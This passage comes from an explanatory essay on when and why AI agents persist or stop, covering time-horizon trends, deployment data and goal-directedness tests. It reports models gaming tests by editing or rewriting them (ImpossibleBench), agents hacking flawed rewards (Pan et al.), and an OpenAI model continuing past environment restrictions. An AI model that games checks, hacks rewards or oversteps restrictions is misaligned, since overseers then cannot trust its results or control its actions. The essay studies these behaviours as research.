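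In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (November 2026), Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues studied the same problem from inside the model. They gave models a list of small programming tasks, such as counting the words that start with a vowel. They then started a line of code for the model, which had to continue it. Some openings were helpful. Others were harmless, such as "0 +", which correct code can follow. The hard ones led towards the wrong calculation, but the model could still get the right result, for instance by multiplying the unwanted part by zero.

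Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming, completed the intended task after 97% of the helpful openings, 63% of the easy obstacles and 15% of the hard ones. The larger Qwen2.5-72B did no better, at 94%, 57% and 12%. But both models are well behind the frontier, and the test did not let them reason before writing. A model that could reason first, or delete the bad opening, might complete the hard cases easily.

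Sen Sharma and colleagues also identified a set of attention heads whose output reflects the task the model is about to carry out. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers fed this output into a separate run of the same model, which described it in words. In several cases where the model failed, the description was still correct. After one "0 +" opening, the model wrote a meaningless complex number, while the description read "I'm counting unique elements in a list using a set." Doubling the influence of these heads corrected only some of the failed lines.

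So a model can fail at an obstacle while it still has a usable representation of its goal, which means a failed detour isn't always a lost objective. We can't infer V from that representation, however, because it includes which task comes next but not how much completing it is worth. We also can't tell how often models fail this way, because the descriptions of failed lines are selected examples.

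### Poor odds and limited room

An agent that knows a way to continue may still have good reason to stop if that way seldom works. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested agents on discovering hidden rules by experiment, first with a fixed number of experiments and then with as many as they chose. In a simulated genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from about 71 to 12 when it could choose how many experiments to run, and its score rose slightly. In a puzzle about transforming sequences of letters, Qwen3-235b cut its calls from 99 to 25 and its score fell by about 6 points, so it probably stopped too soon.

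More steps can even lower an agent's score. GLM-4.5 scored highest in the genetics laboratory with a limit of 25 steps and did worse with higher limits. Luo and colleagues attribute much of the failure in these environments to agents getting locked into their early assumptions. They made better use of long runs by clearing the model's history when it filled up and having the model reread its notes. If greater capability let an agent learn more from further experiments, it would remove this cause of stopping, as the cost model predicts.

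It remains unclear whether poor odds made these agents stop, since an agent can also stop at a sensible point out of habit. In a more suggestive case, *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made models unlearn a well-known algorithm and then try to reinvent it over several rounds. Without feedback from a verifier, their answers became shorter and contained fewer ideas. In extreme cases, the models abandoned the problem or blamed the testing environment. This looks like a loss of confidence that a solution exists, but the shorter answers don't show what chance of success the models would have given themselves.

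*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, found that reasoning models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles than on somewhat easier ones. This is the best-known example of shrinking effort, though it is now dated. Brehm and Self described a similar pattern in people, whose effort drops once a task looks impossible.

One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, is to move a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes ten tokens (words or parts of words), which is a guess, listing the moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from that year, had a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of 200,000 tokens. So a model might write little because a complete answer would not fit.

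A reply from January 2026, *A model of errors in transformers*, concerns the wrong answers rather than the reduced effort. It asked models for the first few moves of a ten-disk puzzle, then for progressively more, and relabelled the disks at random so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the curve fitted a formula for the accumulation of small random errors, which suggests that the models had not lost the ability to reason. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the Tower of Hanoi and eight other kinds of puzzle, also attributes such collapses to errors that compound over long solutions.

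This doesn't explain why effort drops, although it makes a drop more reasonable. If a model's chance of getting 1,000 moves right has fallen close to zero, it gains little by trying harder.

Later models can carry out much longer sequences. GPT-5 usually completed more than 2,000 additions in Sinha and colleagues' test, and an 11-disk puzzle takes 2,047 moves. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide to how GPT-5 or its successors would do on the puzzles, but it suggests that the point where the 2025 models failed was not a fixed limit for reasoning models in general.

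A model's estimate of how much context it has left can affect when it stops as much as the real limit does. According to Fortune (2025), the coding-agent company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared the end of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it seemed to believe it was running out of space, even with plenty left. Cognition described it as the first model aware of its own context window, so this kind of early stopping appeared alongside a new ability. A larger window would help when space is really short, but preventing these mistakes requires more accurate estimates, which a more capable model may or may not make.

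### Habits and instructions

Developers can also change how long an agent persists without waiting for a more capable model. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (October 2026), Dang, Just and Jia trained four copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the same 59,407 recordings of a stronger model working on a command line. The copies differed only in whether they learned from roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each recording. A copy trained only on the openings sees little of what the stronger model does after something goes wrong.

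The copies then made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. Successful attempts rose from 78 for the 4,000-token copy to 97 and then 111, and levelled off at 110 for the 16,000-token copy.

One task required the agent to repair an old Fortran program's build, which has to fail before anyone can fix it. The 4,000-token copy succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts, and the 16,000-token copy in 7 of 8. On another task, which involved collecting data from a website, the 4,000-token copy never recovered after seeing the main bug. It dismissed the bug as acceptable, edited the final report instead of the corrupted data, or used the rest of its budget on an unrelated error. The 16,000-token copy succeeded 5 times, 4 of them after meeting an error and repairing it.

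Yet the 8,000-token copy solved the same website task in all eight attempts. When the 16,000-token copy failed, it had often written a working script, then broken it or got stuck trying to fix a minor formatting flaw. On a text-editor task, the 8,000-token copy succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13 rounds of commands, while the 16,000-token copy succeeded in 3 and averaged 23. Dang and colleagues describe the overall pattern as too little persistence at 4,000 tokens, productive persistence at about 12,000 and too much at 16,000.

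That description goes a little beyond the data, because it rests mainly on successes after errors, the length of runs and a reading of transcripts, not on a count of how often each copy quit. With eight attempts per task, a difference of one or two successes could be chance. On the text-editor task, the 4,000-token copy averaged 28 rounds, more than any of the others, so it did not always give up sooner. Longer recordings also teach skills, not just persistence. Still, the four copies started from the same model, and the choice of training material changed how they responded to failure. A more capable base model trained on the same short openings might well learn the same habit.

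Instructions can have a large effect without any training. OpenAI's 2025 developer guide, *Using GPT-4.1*, recommends three reminders for any agent built on that model: keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, use tools instead of guessing, and, optionally, plan before each action. OpenAI credits the three together with an increase of close to 20% on its internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software. OpenAI also says the reminders turned the model from something like a chatbot into a much more "eager" agent.

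The reminders did not change the model itself, so GPT-4.1 must have had abilities it was not using. It is unknown how much of the gain came from the reminder to keep going. OpenAI gives a separate figure only for planning, which added 4%, and doesn't specify whether the 20% is in percentage points. In February 2026 the company also stopped recommending the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites increasing contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. Contamination matters less when a model is compared with itself, but if GPT-4.1 had already seen some of the fixes, a reminder to continue could have been unusually effective.

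The checklist prompt in PushBench made no difference to the success of Claude Code or Codex CLI, so reminders don't always work. Those products have their own hidden prompts, which may already include an instruction to persist. They may also have struggled with 100 items for a reason that a reminder can't fix.

Greater capability will not reliably make an agent persist when it has been told to stop. OpenAI notes that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which guessed more freely at what the user wanted. If later models also follow instructions more closely, a later model told to report the first error and wait might do so more consistently than an older one. If told to keep working after errors, it might also persist longer than the older model.

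### Indifference to the result

Indifference would be the most reassuring explanation for low persistence, but it has the weakest support. To demonstrate it, researchers would need an agent that stops even though it has found an easy, permitted way to continue, has budget left and has an accurate record of what remains. One result in PushBench comes fairly close. With a memory of its own actions in LangGraph, gpt-5.4 submitted almost no duplicates and never ran out of steps, but it still stopped prematurely in 28% of runs. It may have cared little about the remaining items, but it could also have miscounted or run out of promising searches. Everitt and colleagues' block-building tasks are better suited to this question because they measure ability separately.

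The evidence is stronger for lost progress, undiscovered rules and training, because researchers changed each of these and the agents' results changed too. For instructions, the evidence is OpenAI's own report of several reminders tested together. The idea that poor odds cause agents to stop is still an inference, because none of these studies recorded how likely the agents thought they were to succeed. Cognition observed when Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its work short, but its account is not a controlled test of why.

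Even the GPT-4.1 result doesn't show whether the model had been indifferent to finishing. A reminder to keep going might make the model value finishing more, or it might only make clear that the user wants a finished result before the next reply.

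## Do newer models keep going where older ones stopped?

In at least one documented case, a newer model kept going where earlier ones stopped. In 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of an unreleased model that it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old geometry problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met restrictions in their computing environment, while this one often kept trying. OpenAI treated this as a safety problem and paused access.

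The strong claim predicts this pattern, since the newer model was more capable and kept going where its predecessors stopped. But OpenAI had also trained it for long-running tasks, so either the added capability or the training could have produced the difference.

Training on long tasks could produce the same behaviour as greater capability without making any detour easier. If it rewarded only finished work, it may have made stopping worth less to the model, which raises V, or left the model with a habit of continuing regardless of its chance of success. It may also have taught skills that count as capability, such as recovering from an error several hours into a run. The budget matters too, because an agent that may run for days has time for attempts that an agent with an hour doesn't.

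Some of the persistence may even have come from models forgetting their instructions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, a fault it later reduced by retraining. A model that has forgotten a restriction may continue past it even if it is no more firmly directed at its objective than a model that stops.

OpenAI also describes individual incidents without reporting how often old and new models met the same restriction or how many of each kept going. It presumably chose these incidents because they were troubling. It calls the earlier models less persistent, but they may have stopped because they saw no way forward. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to give a weaker and a stronger model the same long-task training, or compare one model before and after that training.

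Most comparisons between model generations have this problem. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both fields, and because a program can easily check the answers, both suit reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. So models improved fastest on the tasks where training most often rewarded them for getting to a result.

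### From one hour to 27

METR's time horizons cover many more models than OpenAI's account. Like Ord's half-life, a time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then gets six separate runs at each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can produce. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

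P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is 50%.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Between those dates, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

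The cost model shows why this could matter for persistence. With β at 1, which is roughly right for METR's 2025 results, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a 27-hour task about 4% of the time, and an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete it half the time. If each attempt cost either agent c, the expected cost of success would be 28c for the first and 2c for the second. For any objective worth between 2c and 28c, only the second agent has reason to keep trying.

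The horizon estimates for individual models are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR warned that its older task set, which had few very long tasks, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of their human completion times are estimates. The horizons also depend on the statistical method, and one correction by METR (2026) lowered those of recent models by up to 20%.

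METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. He could not test whether the results were biased by METR having stronger people do the harder tasks, as it may have done.

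Equal percentage increases in the horizon don't represent equal gains in ability, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

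The horizons also apply mainly to tidy software tasks. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside two AI companies, at a success rate of 80%. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's analysis, and its METR figures are reconstructed from another capability index, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. An agent that persists through a well-specified task may still give up when it is unclear what counts as finishing.

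### Why success is indirect evidence

METR warns that a time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages. So a model may reach a longer horizon without doing anything that looks like persisting.

Success rates alone can't show whether a newer agent is more persistent than an older one. Suppose the older agent gives up on an obstacle after three failed attempts, each with a 20% chance of working. It will get past 49% of such obstacles. The newer agent gets past about 80%. It may be more persistent, since seven attempts at 20% each would give 79%. But it may still give up after three attempts, with each now working 42% of the time. Or it may get past 80% of the obstacles on its first attempt and never make a second.

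Repeated failures also don't show how persistent a model is. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On the tasks it always failed, more attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped. Its horizon would have been the same whether it quit those tasks after ten minutes or used its whole budget.

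METR also tries to prevent some of the early stopping we'd want to measure. Before the main runs, it tests each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and makes changes to remove spurious failures. This is sensible if the aim is to measure what a model can do, but it makes the horizon a worse guide to what the model would do in an ordinary product.

METR also doesn't count repetitive work as long. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, the PushBench searches for 100 items, which gpt-5.4 often abandoned, would not be long tasks. So a model could have a very long horizon and still stop early on tedious jobs.

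Even so, the horizons are some evidence that newer models keep going for longer. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only given what the agent has already tried. An agent that stopped at its first error would never finish, so newer models must keep going for at least as long as these tasks require. We can't tell whether the older models failed because they gave up or because they kept going and made no progress.

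### How long agents run in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) directly measures how long turns last in ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

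The increase was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during the period. Anthropic argues that if capability were the only cause, the figure would have jumped with each release. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a gradual switch to each new model would have smoothed out any jump. The figure also fell somewhat after mid-January. The fall is better evidence that something other than capability matters, because the models had presumably not become less capable. Anthropic suggests that the figure may have fallen because many new users arrived quickly and existing users returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

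Users affect the length of a turn by choosing the task and deciding how much to supervise. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

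How long a turn runs also depends on the product. A faster version of the same model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and so does a harness that splits the work among several agents running at once. Better capability can therefore shorten turns, so running time, like success, does not measure persistence alone.

Anthropic also had Claude classify why it had stopped, in a sample of half a million turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Lacking a password or some other form of access, which accounted for 12%, is the only listed reason that clearly describes an obstacle. We can't tell from most of these stops whether Claude would look for a way around one.

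Many stops are also intended. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A later model with the same training might stop just as often even if it is much more capable.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models probably helped, but the staff were also learning how to use them. Anthropic concludes that current models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, and that the autonomy we observe is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". If so, agents could start running for much longer without a new model.

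### Do stronger models find more routes?

Some of the extra routes that a more capable agent finds may be unwanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before language-model agents were common. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, the control of a patient's blood sugar, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they defined a true reward, which represented what a designer would want. They trained the agents on flawed substitutes for these rewards, nine in total across the four simulations.

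In one traffic simulation, the true reward depended partly on how long people's journeys took, but the agent's reward depended on the average speed of the cars. The agent controlled cars that were trying to join a highway. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to keep their cars stopped before the merge. The many cars already on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped cars made no progress.

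Pan and colleagues made the networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation. For five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the change was abrupt. As with the 20-step detour, steady growth led to a sudden change, here in the agent's choice of route.

These experiments are closer to the ideal comparison than OpenAI's account, because the reward stayed the same while capability changed. They are less direct evidence about persistence, because the agents were small and specialised and had no obstacle to get past. The agents simply found a better-scoring strategy during training. Still, the experiments show that greater capability alone can make an unwanted strategy achievable.

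A flawed reward doesn't always do more harm as agents become more capable. In one version of Riverraid, the agent was rewarded for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks usually flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. The flaw in the reward did no harm there, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

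*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) asks a similar question about language models. The researchers took existing programming tasks and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. In the one-off version, they changed one expected answer, so that a test might require a function to return 3 where the specification implies 2. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passed must therefore have broken its instructions, and the researchers call the share of passes the cheating rate.

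Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. On the one-off version of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated on 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 49%. All the models date from 2025, so current ones may cheat at quite different rates.

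The main exception is the Claude family, where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7 despite being newer and more capable. OpenAI's newer models were also more capable but improved less on this measure. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to avoid such shortcuts, though the experiment can't show whether it did.

The models also differed in the range of shortcuts they used. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 and o3 each made substantial use of four kinds, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model for programming, relied on editing the tests at least 79% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also tried making the tests read-only. This worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, whose main shortcut was editing them, and less well against models with other shortcuts available, as the cost model would predict.

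The easier the original task, the more often models cheated on its impossible version, although we might expect more cheating on hard problems, where honest work is least likely to succeed. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code, which takes longer to gain in a complicated project. This fits the idea that the effort a detour requires affects whether an agent takes it, but it means that greater difficulty can reduce unwanted persistence.

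GPT-5 cheated much less when it had less opportunity. On the one-off version of a second set of tasks, from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. The models had no tools in that set-up and could only submit a solution and read the test results. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so the lack of tools may not explain the whole gap, but GPT-5 was equally capable in both.

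Instructions mattered just as much. On the conflicting version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop if a test was flawed. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. The prompt had a smaller effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where loosening it raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

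In the main experiments, the harness prompted the model for another attempt after each failure, so a model could not end the run by stopping to explain the problem. Zhong and colleagues then let models end the run by flagging the task for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Much of the two OpenAI models' apparent determination to pass the tests disappeared when they had an accepted way to stop. In the cost model, the flag may have lowered V by giving stopping a recognised purpose and so making it more valuable.

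Whether a high cheating rate indicates high persistence also depends on which objective is meant, as with the missing spreadsheet. A model that rewrites a test is still trying to get the tests to pass, but it has given up on following the specification.

### How much of the rise is due to capability?

Newer models probably complete longer tasks mostly because they are more capable, if we count the skills they gain from training on such tasks. An agent can't finish a 27-hour task just by being willing to continue. In PushBench, blocking early exits helped agents much less than tracking their progress did.

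Nobody has measured how much of the change in persistence at obstacles comes from greater capability. OpenAI's comparison between old and new models is the most direct evidence, but it can't separate greater capability from training for long tasks. Behaviour also changed a great deal when researchers kept the model fixed. Giving GPT-5 a way to flag an impossible task changed its cheating rate by 45 percentage points, while the rates for GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and o3 without that option were within 5 points of each other. Pan and colleagues' simulations are the best evidence that greater capability alone can change behaviour, but they show much simpler agents finding new strategies rather than persisting longer.

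The 27-fold growth in METR's time horizons therefore doesn't show that persistence grew 27-fold, and the next gain in capability may not bring a matching increase. A developer could release a more capable model that is also more inclined to stop and ask. Its time horizon might be longer in METR's tests, where there is nobody to ask, even if it handed work back sooner than its predecessor in everyday use.

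## Can a test separate how hard an agent tries from what it is able to do?

To separate effort from ability, a test needs an estimate of what an agent could have done with full effort. Everitt and colleagues get this estimate by splitting a task into parts and testing a model on each part alone. If the model does worse on the whole task than its results on the parts predict, it has probably left some of its ability unused.

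### A score for unused ability

They define goal-directedness (GD) as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-capability performance − random performance),

where each term is an average over many runs. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the agent made full use of its ability to measure blocks, its towers would average 18 cm, but they actually average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5, so it has made half of the improvement on chance that it is capable of.

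An agent that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1. If 16.5 cm were the best this agent could manage, the same towers would score 1. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated the agent's ability.

Nobody can observe full-capability performance directly, so Everitt and colleagues simulate it. They first give the model a separate task of estimating the height of one block. Each reading varies randomly around the true height, with a standard deviation of 10%, and the model can take any number of readings. They record the errors in its final estimates. The simulation then takes the real block heights from a tower-building run, adds one of the recorded errors to each, and picks the two blocks that now look tallest. The combined true height of those two blocks is what the model would have achieved if it had measured every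 block as carefully as it measured the single one. They repeat the simulation 10,000 times and average the results.

### Four building tasks

Building the tallest two-block tower is the first of four tasks, each with versions for three, four and five blocks. In the second task, the model knows the block heights and only has to state how to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. There are 3 ways to divide three blocks and 15 ways to divide five, so a careful model could check them all. The separate tests for this task cover listing the possible divisions, working out the tower heights and choosing the best division.

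The third task requires the model to build the two towers as well. To make this harder, the environment replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia passage 20% of the time. The fourth task is the same except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more readings, but went ahead without them and built suboptimal towers.

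But taking fewer readings isn't always a sign of low effort. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and still built the tallest possible tower. The score handles this case correctly because it depends on the tower, not the number of readings. Most models, however, took fewer readings and also built worse towers.

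The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are harder to explain by inability. Both were nearly perfect when they only had to build towers to a given plan. But on the third task, where they had to choose the plan and then build it, they did no better than the other models, so their scores were lower. A model that can do each part but does poorly on the whole task has some other problem, which may be low effort. This is evidence that inability doesn't explain all low persistence.

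Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built equally well in both settings, although they measured less carefully within a larger task. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether models become less impatient towards the end of a task. The cost model gives a possible reason, because near the end an agent has little work left and still has the whole benefit to gain.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score is more likely to reflect something stable about a model and not just how it reacts to one prompt.

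### Rebuilding a fallen tower

The falling-tower test measures persistence more directly. The agent has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses when it reaches a preset height. In one run, an early GPT-4 model's tower fell at five blocks. The model reasoned that the wind might make the task infeasible, and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, started over and stacked all 15. Apart from the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order on this test as on goal-directedness.

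Unlike the score, the falling tower doesn't separate effort from ability. The agent gets a message that strong winds are making construction very difficult, and it can't know whether the next tower will stand. If it expects another collapse, it has good reason to stop, however much it values a finished tower. The GPT-4 model may simply have been more pessimistic about the next tower than Gemini was.

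### Telling a model to try harder

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on the two-block tower by telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its measuring ability should have allowed.

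*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in five models of about the same age. When a prompt described a task as meaningless or futile, the models wrote shorter and worse answers, which another model judged to show less effort. Prompts meant to motivate, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, helped only in some cases. In the cost model, calling a task meaningless lowers V, while calling it futile, by saying it is probably too difficult, lowers p. Effort fell in both cases, so a drop in effort alone isn't enough to tell whether V or p has changed.

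Newer models respond to encouragement too. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. For each model and task, they compared versions written with and without an appeal to do well. A panel of other models, which couldn't see the prompts, preferred the version with the appeal 76.8% of the time, excluding ties. The effect was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal also made the texts longer, by about 66 words for the incident reports, so the panel may have been partly rewarding length. Even so, the models could evidently produce work that the panel preferred to their default output.

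Zhou and Ackerman then tried to motivate each model with outcomes it preferred. They first had the model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies or saving different numbers of lives, and used its choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted at least 89% of the choices held back for checking. They then told the model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. The panel preferred the texts written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

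So a model's choices between outcomes are a poor guide to how hard it will work for them, which makes V difficult to measure by asking. The null result may be partly due to the set-up, since a model might not believe that an imaginary sponsor will fund anything. But the models wrote worse texts when the sponsor's cause was harmful than when there was no sponsor, so they did respond to some of what the prompt said.

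### Does the score really correct for ability?

The score assumes three things, one of which is that a small, separate task needs little motivation. If a model is also careless when it measures a single block, the simulation will underestimate what it can do, and the score will make it look more goal-directed than it is. Suppose the simulated towers in the example had averaged 17 cm instead of 18. The agent's 16.5 cm towers would have scored 0.75 instead of 0.5.

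There is slight evidence that an agent needs little encouragement to measure a single block. In the sample runs that Everitt and colleagues published, Gemini 2.0 Flash took five readings of a block after the encouraging prompt and five after the discouraging one. There was only one run with each prompt, and the two runs used different blocks.

The score also assumes that abilities combine predictably, which is often false in long tasks. For Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, a simulation that assumed 99% accuracy at every step would predict a correct total after 15 steps in 86% of runs, but Qwen3-32B was correct in fewer than half. With random performance close to zero, its score would be below 0.6, as if it had stopped trying. Yet part of the decline came from length alone, since models were less accurate at step 100 than at the start even when Sinha and colleagues gave them an error-free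 history. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also found that inserting extra text damaged the model's written counter far more than its processing of each step, so a model can lose its place in a task even when it can handle every part.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether a long record could explain the gap in the Gemini models. They led each model through the parts one after another in a single conversation, so that it had at least as much text to deal with as in the full task. The models generally still did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so a long record is not the main explanation, at least in tasks this short. But leading a model through the parts also spares it from deciding when to move on, so poor planning could produce the same gap as low effort. The models did have trouble planning at first. In three of the four tasks, they needed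 a hint before they reliably understood that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best.

The simulation's third assumption, that using an ability takes the same effort in every setting, matters most for forecasting persistence. Suppose the agent in the tower example takes five readings when it has one block to measure. Measuring five blocks with equal care would take 25 readings, but the agent measures each block once and stops at five. Suppose also that each reading takes one unit of effort and each extra centimetre of tower is worth 10 units of effort to the agent. The other 20 readings would take 20 units and raise the tower from 16.5 to 18 cm, a gain worth only 15 units, so it makes sense for the agent to skip them.

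Suppose a newer model has the same objective and measures just as accurately, but each reading requires half as much effort. The 20 readings now require 10 units of effort, so it takes them, and its score rises from 0.5 to 1. The score corrects for what an agent can do but not for how much effort the agent needs to do it. If a later model scored higher, we couldn't conclude that it valued the objective more. It might have persisted more because each reading required less effort, as the strong claim predicts.

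### What newer models can add

The blocks tasks may already be too easy for this purpose. *GDM paper*, a short critique on an online forum, reports that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It points out that a test with so little room for improvement can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. It also notes that the method only works for tasks that divide cleanly into parts whose results predict the result of the whole. Much of the work people give agents doesn't divide this way.

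Everitt and colleagues also left out the reasoning models of early 2025, because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with the models of late 2026.

A repeat would face a further complication, because many newer models have an effort setting that changes how much computation they use. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied this setting on eight models while keeping the tasks and the harness fixed. On the SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, its runs averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and nearly twice as many, 28.4, at a higher setting.

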